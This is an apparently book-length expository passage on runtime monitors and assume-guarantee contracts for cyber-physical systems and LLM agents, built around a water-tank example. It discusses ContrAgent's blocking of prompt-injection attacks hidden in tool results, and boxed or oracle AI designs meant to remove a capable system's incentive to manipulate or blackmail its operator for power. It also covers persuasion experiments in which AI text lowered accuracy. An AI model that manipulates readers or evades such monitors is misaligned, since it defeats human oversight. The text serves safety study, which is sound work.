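An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may forget one of the model's assumptions. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a five-step method for deriving the monitor from the verified model.

1. The engineers write the model as a loop. Each pass consists of a decision by the controller followed by a change in the physical world. They prove in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such models, that the system stays safe however often the loop repeats.
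2. They take a single pass and ask whether it could turn the values measured before into the values measured afterwards. In symbols, the question is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), where α is one pass of the loop, x stands for the model's variables and x⁺ for the values observed afterwards.
3. The prover reduces this question to plain arithmetic on the old and new values. The reduction is itself a proof, so whenever the arithmetic condition is true, the model allows the observed change.
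4. While the real system runs, the monitor inserts the measurements into the condition.
5. If the condition is false, a safe fallback takes control.

For the tank, let h be the level at the start of an hour and h⁺ the level at the end, both in metres. Let u be 1 if the pump ran and 0 if it didn't. According to the model, there is some demand d between 0.1 and 0.4 metres for which

h⁺ = h + 0.6u − d.

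The monitor cannot measure d, but it doesn't need to. Solving for d and inserting the limits gives

0.1 ≤ h + 0.6u − h⁺ ≤ 0.4,

which contains only the two readings and the pump command. If the pump was off and the level fell from 3.2 to 2.9 metres, the middle expression is 0.3 and the hour passes. If the level fell to 2.5, the expression is 0.7, and no demand that the model allows can explain it.

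*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a condition like this a model monitor, because it checks whether the model is accurate. A controller monitor checks whether the verified model of the controller allows a decision. The tank program's controller monitor requires u = 1 when h is below 3 and u = 0 otherwise, and it can run before the command takes effect. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the monitor sits between the controller and the machinery and can veto a decision.

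A controller monitor needs no access to the controller's code, so it also works for a neural network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the example of a simple car at position p that chooses a new velocity v⁺ for the next T seconds. The monitor's main condition is p + Tv⁺ > 0, which means the car's position will still be above zero when it next chooses a velocity. The network can choose any velocity that meets this condition.

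If the tank's readings have passed both monitors every hour so far, they form a history that the model allows. The safety proof covers all such histories, so the readings have stayed in the proved range. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The robot's safety then depends on whether its physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check while the robot runs.

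### What the monitor cannot detect

The tank's monitor compares readings taken an hour apart, so it can't detect the town drawing all of an hour's 30 cubic metres in the first ten minutes, which the original proof had to exclude. If that happened when the level was 2.6 metres, the level would dip to 2.4 metres, below the proved range, without triggering an alarm.

Errors can also cancel out. If the pump weakens and adds only 40 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 10, the level rises by 0.3 metres. It would rise by the same amount if the pump were healthy and the town drew 30. The monitor would detect the weak pump only when demand rose above 20.

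The monitor needs some tolerance for errors in the gauge, and this hides more. With an error of up to 0.1 metres in each reading, the permitted range for the middle expression widens to between −0.1 and 0.6. A demand of 80 cubic metres an hour could then pass unnoticed for an hour, if the errors happened to combine in the worst way. Comparing readings n hours apart reduces this figure to 40 + 40/n, or 50 cubic metres after four hours. (*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state the monitor can observe only in part.)

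A slow drift is worse, because the monitor can only compare one reading with another. Suppose the gauge reads too high, and its error grows by one centimetre every hour. In the readings, this looks the same as demand being 1 cubic metre an hour lower than it is, which the model nearly always allows. After 200 hours, the gauge reads 2 metres too high. The program keeps the reading near 3 metres while the real level is near 1, and both monitors still pass. ModelPlex therefore tests the model's predictions about the readings but doesn't establish fidelity, which still depends on occasional checks with a measuring rod.

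### When the fallback comes too late

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* defines a fallback as a controller that takes only actions allowed by the verified controller model. This is enough when the main controller chooses a bad action, because the fallback replaces it with one that the proof covers. When the environment no longer behaves as modeled, the proof doesn't cover the fallback's actions either.

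A robot can often stop. According to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), stopping keeps it from actively running into obstacles, although something may still run into it. The tank can't be stopped in this way, because the town keeps drawing water whatever the pump does.

Suppose a large fire raises total demand to 120 cubic metres an hour. The fire starts just as the program takes a reading of 3 metres, so the program leaves the pump off.

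1. In the first hour the level falls by 1.2 metres, to 1.8.
2. The monitor then finds that the level has fallen three times as far as the model allows, and raises the alarm.
3. The program starts the pump, but demand exceeds supply by 60 cubic metres an hour, so the level keeps falling by 0.6 metres an hour.
4. The remaining 0.8 metres last 80 minutes. The tank reaches 1 metre 2 hours and 20 minutes after the fire began.

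The pump is already running during those 80 minutes and isn't enough, so it can't serve as the fallback. Somebody has to reduce the outflow, for instance by moving the fire brigade's hoses to the river, and the contract has to name that person.

More frequent readings would help, but with a gauge error of 0.1 metres, the monitor could not confirm that the level was falling too fast until half an hour had passed. If the pump started then, the tank would reach 1 metre after 2 hours and 50 minutes. A flow meter on the outlet could detect the fire almost immediately and extend that time to 3 hours and 20 minutes. A burst main that drained more than 200 cubic metres an hour could lower the level from 3 metres to below 1 before the first hourly alarm.

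The fallback therefore needs its own contract, with a weaker assumption that still holds after the first one has failed. For the tank, it could assume that total demand never exceeds 120 cubic metres an hour and that somebody can bring it below 60 within 80 minutes of an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves a safety result for robots that keep a fallback plan ready at every step. The proof similarly assumes that the monitor never misses a fault in the robot's perception and that a workable fallback exists at the start.

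### Monitoring an AI agent's tool calls

The tank's monitors use a few numbers and known physics. An office assistant that issues refunds and sends emails can be monitored through its sequence of tool calls instead, since it has no equations of motion. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks this sequence against assume-guarantee contracts.

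The contracts use simple tests that a program can decide without a language model, such as whether the agent has called the refund tool or whether an amount is at most 42 dollars. Temporal logic combines the tests with operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). For example,

G(refund → F confirmation)

means that after every refund, the agent must eventually send a confirmation. The assumption may refer only to things the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The guarantee may refer to anything.

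Suppose an agent reads the tank's gauge with one tool and commands the pump with another. The assumption is that the gauge never returns "no signal", and the guarantee is that the agent never starts the pump when the last reading is above 4.5 metres. At each step, ContrAgent gives one of three verdicts:

- *idle*, if the assumption has failed for good, as when the gauge returns "no signal";
- *fail*, if the assumption hasn't failed for good but the guarantee has, as when the agent asks to start the pump at 4.7 metres;
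- *active* in all other cases, including when the agent still has to send a confirmation and has time to do so.

ContrAgent can block a forbidden call before it happens and send the agent an explanation, for example that it must check the policy first. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, although this doesn't undo what the tool has already done. An operator who reads the report learns whether to look for the fault in the agent or in its surroundings.

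The verdict on a completed session can be misleading, however, because a later fault in the surroundings can hide an earlier breach by the agent. If the agent starts the pump at 4.7 metres in the third hour and the gauge fails in the ninth, the verdict in the third hour is *fail*, but the final verdict is *idle*, because a completed session counts as idle if the assumption failed at any point. Abadi and Lamport's rule that the guarantee must outlast the assumption by one step prevents this problem. When the recordings are used to assign blame, the verdict for each step, which ContrAgent also computes, is a better guide.

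#### Test results

Xiao and Liu work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's software. In the only live test, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash handled customer requests in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure allowed some tasks but not others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
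| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure added to the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the agent that had the procedure in its instructions blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. The task completion rate fell from 90 to 68 percent, since a monitor cannot make an agent more capable.

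Three further tests used recordings. In the first, attackers had hidden instructions in emails and other tool results. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. The contracts used the benchmark's own reference solutions to decide which recipients were legitimate, and an ordinary company wouldn't have those. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call; some only distracted the agent, for instance. A version with contracts learned from the attacks lowered the share to 1.7 percent, but Xiao and colleagues scored it on those same attacks.

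In the second test, ContrAgent checked 571 records for unsafe behaviour. It found 87 percent of the unsafe ones, and 97 percent of its warnings were correct. The third test shows why it matters to check the steps as well as the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed between 25 and 60 percent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but for every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Much of this was due to a single rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59, 26 and 19 percent of tasks cleanly in all four attempts in the three fields.

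These results are good evidence that fixed rules about tool calls can be fast and accurate. They provide little evidence about whether ContrAgent can distinguish failed assumptions from broken guarantees, because no benchmark scored whether it attributed failures correctly. ContrAgent also relies on the agent framework to report events accurately, and it cannot interpret the meaning of text.

### Whether an agent needs three layers

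ContrAgent checks tool calls, and ModelPlex checks physical changes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safe agent needs three separate layers of checks, because the information they need arrives at three different times. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

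1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that forgets the water, enters a room during rest hours or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
2. The operational layer checks whether the current surroundings are among those for which somebody has certified the robot. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer removes that visit. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so it sets a speed limit.
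3. The functional layer acts while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm. When it finds that someone has moved the furniture in room 18, it reports this to the layers above, which can revise the plan.

Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption of the next. (Bensalem and colleagues also attach a probability to each layer and derive limits for the whole system.)

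They claim to prove that at least three layers are necessary. The proof starts from three requirements: the agent's permission must be settled before any observation, the state of the world can be certified only after observing it, and safe movement can be certified only during the movement. A two-stage design then either breaks one of these requirements or, in their words, must "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure" inside one component.

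The second alternative removes most of the claim's force. If a single program makes all three checks at the right times, it counts as three hidden layers under the theorem, so no working design could be a counterexample. The only remaining claim is that some checks have to happen at different times. Bensalem and colleagues make a reasonable practical argument for separate components, that outsiders can audit them individually, but it concerns convenience and evidence, not what is possible.

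The requirements are also too strong. The third rejects worst-case proofs made in advance as too conservative for practical use, but the tank's hourly program has such a proof, and it never prevents the program from doing its job. The recipient still has to monitor demand, but one proof beforehand and one monitor during operation are enough to support the guarantee about the level. The monitor checks the state of the world and the system's movement in one formula. According to the proof, two-stage designs cannot properly do this, because the certificate for the surroundings would then change at every step. That change makes their probabilities harder to define, but a model monitor's verdict also changes at every step, and the safety proof still covers the readings up to the first alarm.

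The first requirement doesn't fit the care home either. The user layer can check the scheduled rest hours in advance, but a resident may fall asleep outside them, so the robot cannot know whether the caregiver's instruction permits a visit until it looks into the room.

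## Releasing text to human readers

A pump command has the same effect on the tank whoever sends it, so a monitor can compare that effect with what a model of the tank predicts. But the effect of a text depends on how each reader acts on it.

### A memo about the water tank

Suppose the pump needs a five-hour repair, and the operator asks the AI system whether the tank can manage without it. The level is 3.2 metres. The AI system writes this memo:

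> If demand does not exceed 40 cubic metres an hour, the pump can stay off for five hours and the tank will still hold at least 1.2 metres of water afterwards.

If the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by 0.4 metres an hour and ends at 3.2 − 5 × 0.4 = 1.2 metres, within the town's limits. But the operator overlooks the last sentence, and the mechanic takes the pump apart on the day of the summer fair, when the town draws 55 cubic metres an hour. The level falls to 1 metre after four hours and to 0.45 metres by the end of the five-hour repair.

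The memo contains no mistake. In the sandbox, examiners could have run a program to check its format, for instance that it has at most 50 words and includes a sentence about its assumptions. They could have recalculated the 1.2 metres and confirmed that the limit of 40 matches the one in the tank's contract. If a text includes quotations, a program can compare each one with its source letter by letter, and if it includes a formal proof, a proof checker can check it. (A quotation can match its source and still mislead, for example if the next sentence in the source withdraws it.)

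None of this shows whether the operator understands that "demand" includes the hoses at the fair, believes that the limit matters, and acts on it. The examiners can prove that

pump off for five hours ∧ demand at most 40 throughout ⟹ level at least 1 metre.

The tank is safe only if a second statement is also true:

operator switches the pump off for five hours ⟹ demand at most 40 throughout.

This assumption is about a person and a five-hour period that hasn't happened yet. Even checking the flow meter beforehand would not fully discharge it.

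### Boxed Myopic AI

The operator's mistake was an accident, but much of the theoretical work on text from AI systems concerns the danger that a very capable system might write whatever leads its readers to give it more power. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed Boxed Myopic AI, a system that has no incentive to do this. They developed it further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

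1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
2. The system chooses the text that it predicts will earn the most reward in the current episode. It is "myopic" because it ignores rewards in later episodes.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.
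4. The text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves. By then the operator has already given all the episode's rewards, so nothing that happens outside can increase them.

#### The space-limited prior

This reasoning assumes that the system understands its situation correctly, but the system has to learn this from experience. Two explanations may fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, it is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the operator has left. A system that adopted the second explanation might try to trick the operator into starting a process that alters the memory.

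Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior, the weight each explanation has before any evidence. They treat an explanation as a program that predicts observations and rewards. The program may use unlimited memory between episodes, but only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode. Other things being equal, its weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a program that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. A program that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

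They call a world model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything that the current episode's text causes outside the room. Their main safety theorem is that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, the most probable model is always benign) = 1.

The proof combines three facts.

1. With probability 1, the most probable model eventually predicts almost perfectly.
2. Every non-benign model that predicts this well needs more memory than the true model. This is an assumption.
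3. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the system eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one.

If all three hold, the system cannot keep returning to non-benign models, because each one would need more memory than the true model and also no more than the true model, which is a contradiction.

The evidence for the assumption in step 2 is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard learning tasks and found that successful programs for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. This comparison, which they present as preliminary, was between different environments, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. The theorem also gives no date by which the model becomes benign, and nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

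#### Convincing answers and correct answers

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the system's incentives. Suppose Boxed Myopic AI had written the memo about the pump. The operator gives the reward in the room, and the tank runs low after the episode ends, so the system would have no incentive either to empty the tank or to keep it full. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, but the reward measures what the operator thinks of the text. The memo might earn more without its last sentence, because it would be more reassuring.

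They acknowledge that the system has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and that correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. They don't consider this dangerous, since people can experiment until the system works properly. If a solution turns out to be faulty, the operators have learned something about the problem, and next time they can also ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. This answer is reasonable for mistakes that people notice and can repair, but it doesn't help with advice that causes irreversible damage the first time somebody follows it.

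Cohen and colleagues also ask whether the system could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But doing nothing also means not using the text. Repairing the pump requires acting on the memo, and the sealed room offers no protection at that point.

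One variant in the 2021 paper rewards the system for the accuracy of the operator's beliefs rather than for pleasing the operator. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability p that it will happen. The system's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose the event is that the tank falls below 1 metre during the repair, and it does. An operator who has forgotten about the fair might have entered 1 percent, for a score of −4.6. If the memo had prompted the operator to check the calendar, the answer might have been 90 percent, for a score of −0.1. Cohen and colleagues propose this variant without testing it, but examiners could use the same score to compare drafts of a memo by showing them to volunteers.

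### Oracles and unread answers

An older idea is the oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate answers may still benefit from manipulating its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads.

1. Somebody asks the oracle for a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and it produces an answer o.
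2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits until F is known and gives a reward for accuracy, such as −(F − o)².
3. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards.

The oracle does best by answering with E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from influencing readers, because it earns no reward when someone reads the answer.

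This counterfactual oracle depends on what happens to the unread answers. The automatic system must be safe from manipulation and able to measure the result. The question "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

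Even when these conditions hold, the prediction describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. After publication, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once that forecast is published. Training reduced the oracle's error to zero only for forecasts that nobody read.

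For warnings, a difference between the prediction and the outcome is welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that people will prevent from coming true. If an oracle predicts that the tank will fall to 0.45 metres, the operator can postpone the repair. The contract has to state that the number describes what would happen without the warning. Otherwise, a reader might take it as a forecast of what will happen.

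### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the company example, a forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. A performatively stable prediction is one that is still the best fit to the outcomes after people have reacted to it. They study whether a forecaster can find a stable prediction by publishing a forecast, observing the result, fitting a new forecast to it, and repeating. Their condition for success is

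ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the outcomes move when the forecast changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the penalty for errors), and β (unrelated to the β above) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the condition holds, the forecasts converge to a single stable point; otherwise, they may never settle. For a loss of half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition holds when a one-unit change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one unit.

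Suppose the waterworks publishes a forecast f of the day's demand in cubic metres an hour, and the townspeople save water when the forecast is high. Each day's forecast is the previous day's actual demand. In all three cases below, a forecast of 30 would result in a demand of 30.

| Actual demand | ε | Forecasts on the first five days |
|---|---|---|
| 45 − 0.5f | 0.5 | 32, 29, 30.5, 29.8, 30.1 |
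| 60 − f | 1 | 32, 28, 32, 28, 32 |
| 75 − 1.5f | 1.5 | 32, 27, 34.5, 23.3, 40.1 |

In the third case, the forecasts themselves push demand past the limit of 40 on the fourth day, and the waterworks publishes that figure as its forecast for the fifth. The contract for a published forecast therefore needs a clause about how strongly its readers react.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee an honest forecast either. The following example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues to the tank. Suppose people fill their bathtubs when they expect a water shortage, so that the chance of a shortage is 60 percent plus a fifth of the announced chance. An announcement of 75 percent is then exactly right, with an expected squared error of 0.188. An announcement of 83 percent is false, because the chance rises only to 77 percent, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183. The exaggeration makes a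 shortage more likely and the outcome therefore easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem for scoring rules that normally reward honesty. For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

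If several forecasts would come true, somebody has to choose among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes an oracle that returns a set of answers, so it does not have to choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues train their predictor only on fixed data, so that the effects of its answers never become a training signal. They leave the choice to a separate program with explicit criteria that people can audit. None of these approaches makes a self-consistent forecast a good one. In an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable forecast can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

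People can make a prediction come true even without a real predictor. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A held 1 dollar. Box B held 3 dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only box B. In a study of 601 people, 42 to 45 percent took only box B when they believed an AI system had made the prediction, compared with 15 percent when a random device had filled the box.

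In another study, 201 people played five rounds, and each person's prediction stayed the same throughout. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, entirely because the participants changed their behaviour. A waterworks that judged a forecaster only by its track record could mistake such influence for skill.

### Experiments on readers

Text from AI systems changes what people believe. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) further on a 100-point scale than a 200-word text by the same model, so the text alone must have moved them about 7 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

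The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the settings that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling another model to invent facts produced more false claims but no more persuasion, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making the models persuasive. This supports Cohen and colleagues' concern about convincing answers, because rewarding a system for persuading its readers can make its text less accurate even if nobody intends to deceive them.

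How much a text changes people's opinions may not predict how much it changes their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions after a conversation of about seven minutes. People whom the conversation tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

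With so few conditions the correlations are imprecise, and signing a petition is much easier than running a waterworks. Still, the correlations are a reason to test what readers do as well as what they say they have understood, because an operator may pass a quiz about the demand limit and still not look at the meter.

People are also poor at catching errors in AI advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence, of which it answered 46 correctly. Showing people the system's two most likely answers improved their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the system was right, but the 5.3-point change when it was wrong could have been due to chance. Participants adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was correct and 61 percent when it was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier experiments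 in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts when answering medical questions, and people using an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer. It also warns that ignoring good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice.

Readers can learn how far to trust a system if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the true answer to each question and adjusted their reliance on the AI system's advice within a few rounds. Outside the laboratory, this feedback often comes late or not at all. For example, the tank's operator could follow fifty memos successfully on ordinary days and learn nothing about the demand limit.

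### Securing the reader's side

#### A narrow answer format

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits of information, which leaves little room for manipulation. But safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Two oracles that each supply five bits of one answer could together deliver a harmful message, unless somebody can verify the first part before asking for the second. Because people always read the answers, an answer can also be self-fulfilling, as when an oracle names a stock and investors buy it.

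For the pump repair, a narrow format makes the original problem worse, because a plain "yes" can't include the limit of 40. The operator would have to ask whether the pump can stay off for five hours at a demand of 55, which requires already knowing that demand matters. A short list doesn't make readers more critical either, judging by the participants who saw only two candidate answers. The format also rules out explanations and unexpected suggestions, such as doing the repair at night.

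#### A text that carries its conditions

A better memo would make the answer depend on the condition. At 3.2 metres, the tank holds 220 cubic metres above the safe minimum, so the pump can stay off for 220 hours divided by the demand. The AI system could send this table instead:

| Highest demand you expect (cubic metres an hour) | Longest time the pump can stay off |
|---|---|
| 20 | 11 hours |
| 40 | 5 hours 30 minutes |
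| 55 | 4 hours |
| 80 | 2 hours 45 minutes |

The operator has to estimate demand to get an answer from the table. The examiners can prove every row. The memo no longer assumes that demand stays below 40, but it does assume that the operator's estimate is right and that anyone who passes the memo on includes the whole table.

The evidence for just adding a warning is harder to judge. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments with disclaimers, highlighted passages and general warnings, but they measure outcomes as different as the choice of a car and the use of diagnostic advice. The petition experiments also suggest that information may change people's opinions more than their behaviour. Each added condition makes the text longer, and readers of a memo with twenty conditions can miss the one that matters. The writer may still have to include some if the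 law imposes a duty to warn.

#### A required check

The waterworks could also enforce the check by fitting a lock to the pump's power switch. The operator enters the planned length of the repair and the highest demand expected, and a program divides 220 by the demand to get the longest repair allowed, in hours. The lock opens only if the planned repair is no longer than that. For a demand of 55, it allows four hours and refuses five. The proof then no longer depends on whether the operator has read the whole memo, but it still depends on the demand figure, which a hurried operator might enter from habit. Connecting the lock to the flow meter can prevent an entry below current demand, but somebody still has to watch for a rise during the repair.

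A milder procedure requires readers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI system's. Psychologists call such procedures cognitive forcing, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes an experiment that used them with wrong suggestions about nutrition. The waterworks could also send the operator an occasional practice memo with a planted error and reveal the error immediately, which would supply the feedback that normal work lacks. All these procedures take time on every use, including the many times the advice is right. The lock also needs a measurable condition, and advice about which contractor to hire may not have one.

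#### Independent review

A second reader of the same memo may overlook the same sentence. It is safer to give the reviewer only the question and the data, and then compare the reviewer's answer with the memo's. A reviewer who knew about the fair and divided 220 by 55 would find the problem in a minute.

The reviewer can also be an AI system. Cohen and colleagues suggest putting two systems in the sealed room to argue for opposite answers. The idea, which comes from earlier work on AI debate, is that false arguments are less likely to convince the operator when an intelligent opponent looks for their weak points. The operator still has to judge which system is right, and neither system can mention the fair unless somebody has told it about the fair.

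Bengio and colleagues propose an automatic review of an answer's likely effects before it is released. A predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the release, and a separate program withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. If the memo raised the chance of an empty tank from 1 to 5 percent, the log-odds would rise by 1.65. This check could stop a true memo that readers are likely to misuse. However, their safety argument excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes due to missing data. If the predictor had no information about the fair, the program might release the memo.

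Every review takes time, and a strict threshold will block useful answers. The waterworks could limit both problems by requiring review only for advice that takes the pump out of service, since an operator who can still switch the pump on has a chance to correct a mistake.

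## Combining guarantees along a chain of recipients

The operator who receives the memo about the pump passes instructions to a mechanic. The tank program takes its reading from one device and sends its command to another. Many outputs pass through several recipients, and each recipient can have its own contract. Finding out what the whole chain guarantees requires combining the contracts and working out which assumptions the parts satisfy for one another and which remain unmet.

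### The composition formula

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines the composition of two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) as the strongest contract that meets three requirements. Any part that satisfies the first contract and any part that satisfies the second must together satisfy the composition. In any environment the composition allows, the first part must provide what the second assumes, and the second must provide what the first assumes. For contracts in saturated form, the formula for the composition follows in four steps.

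1. The combined parts must meet both guarantees, so the joint guarantee is G = G₁ ∩ G₂.
2. The first part provides what the second assumes if every behaviour that the environment allows is either in A₂ or outside G₁.
3. In the same way, every such behaviour must be either in A₁ or outside G₂.
4. In saturated form, every behaviour outside G₁ is in A₁, and every behaviour outside G₂ is in A₂. The largest set that meets the conditions in steps 2 and 3 is therefore

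A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

In words, the surroundings must meet both assumptions, but they don't have to prevent anything that the parts already prevent.

Suppose a second program controls a valve that keeps the town's demand at or below 40 cubic metres an hour, provided the valve has power. The tank program keeps the level safe, provided demand stays at or below 40. If the other clauses of the tank's contract hold, we can describe a history by three yes-or-no facts, which are whether the valve has power, whether demand stays at or below 40, and whether the level stays safe. This gives eight cases.

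| Valve has power | Demand at most 40 | Level safe | Both parts meet their contracts | In the joint assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes | No |

If both parts work, only the four cases in which both meet their contracts can occur. Of these, only the first row satisfies the joint assumption, and it is also the only one in which the valve has power. So if the valve has power, the level is safe. The joint assumption no longer needs the clause about demand because the valve ensures that it holds, but it still needs the clause about power because neither part supplies power.

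The calculation also works in reverse. An author who knows what the whole system must do and already has one part can compute the contract for the missing part, which Incer and colleagues call the quotient. Suppose the town wants a safe level whenever the power is on, and already has the tank program. Under the quotient, the missing part may assume that the power is on and that the tank program keeps its contract, and it must hold demand at or below 40. The valve program does this. The town could later replace it with any program whose contract refines the valve program's, without rechecking the rest of the system.

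### When each part relies on the other

The tank program relies on the valve, but not vice versa. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give an example of two processes that rely on each other. One process controls a number c and the other controls a number d. Both numbers start at 0. The first repeatedly sets c to the current value of d, and the second repeatedly sets d to the current value of c.

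Suppose the first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is always 0. Together they keep both numbers at 0, because both start at 0, and if both have been 0 up to some step, the next step can only copy a 0.

If we replace "always 0" with "eventually 1", the first process still satisfies its contract, because c would soon become 1 if d became and stayed 1. The second process satisfies its contract for the same reason. But when they run together, both numbers stay at 0 forever. This violates neither contract, because neither process's assumption about the other is met.

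"Always 0" is a safety property, which means that any violation happens at a particular moment. One of the processes would have to break it first, while the other still satisfied it. "Eventually 1" can't be violated at a particular moment, because at every step there is still time to fulfil it.

The same thing can happen with people. If the mechanic promises to return the pump once the operator has signed the work order, and the operator promises to sign once the pump is back, both can keep their promises even if neither acts and the tank runs dry.

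#### A condition that makes circular reasoning sound

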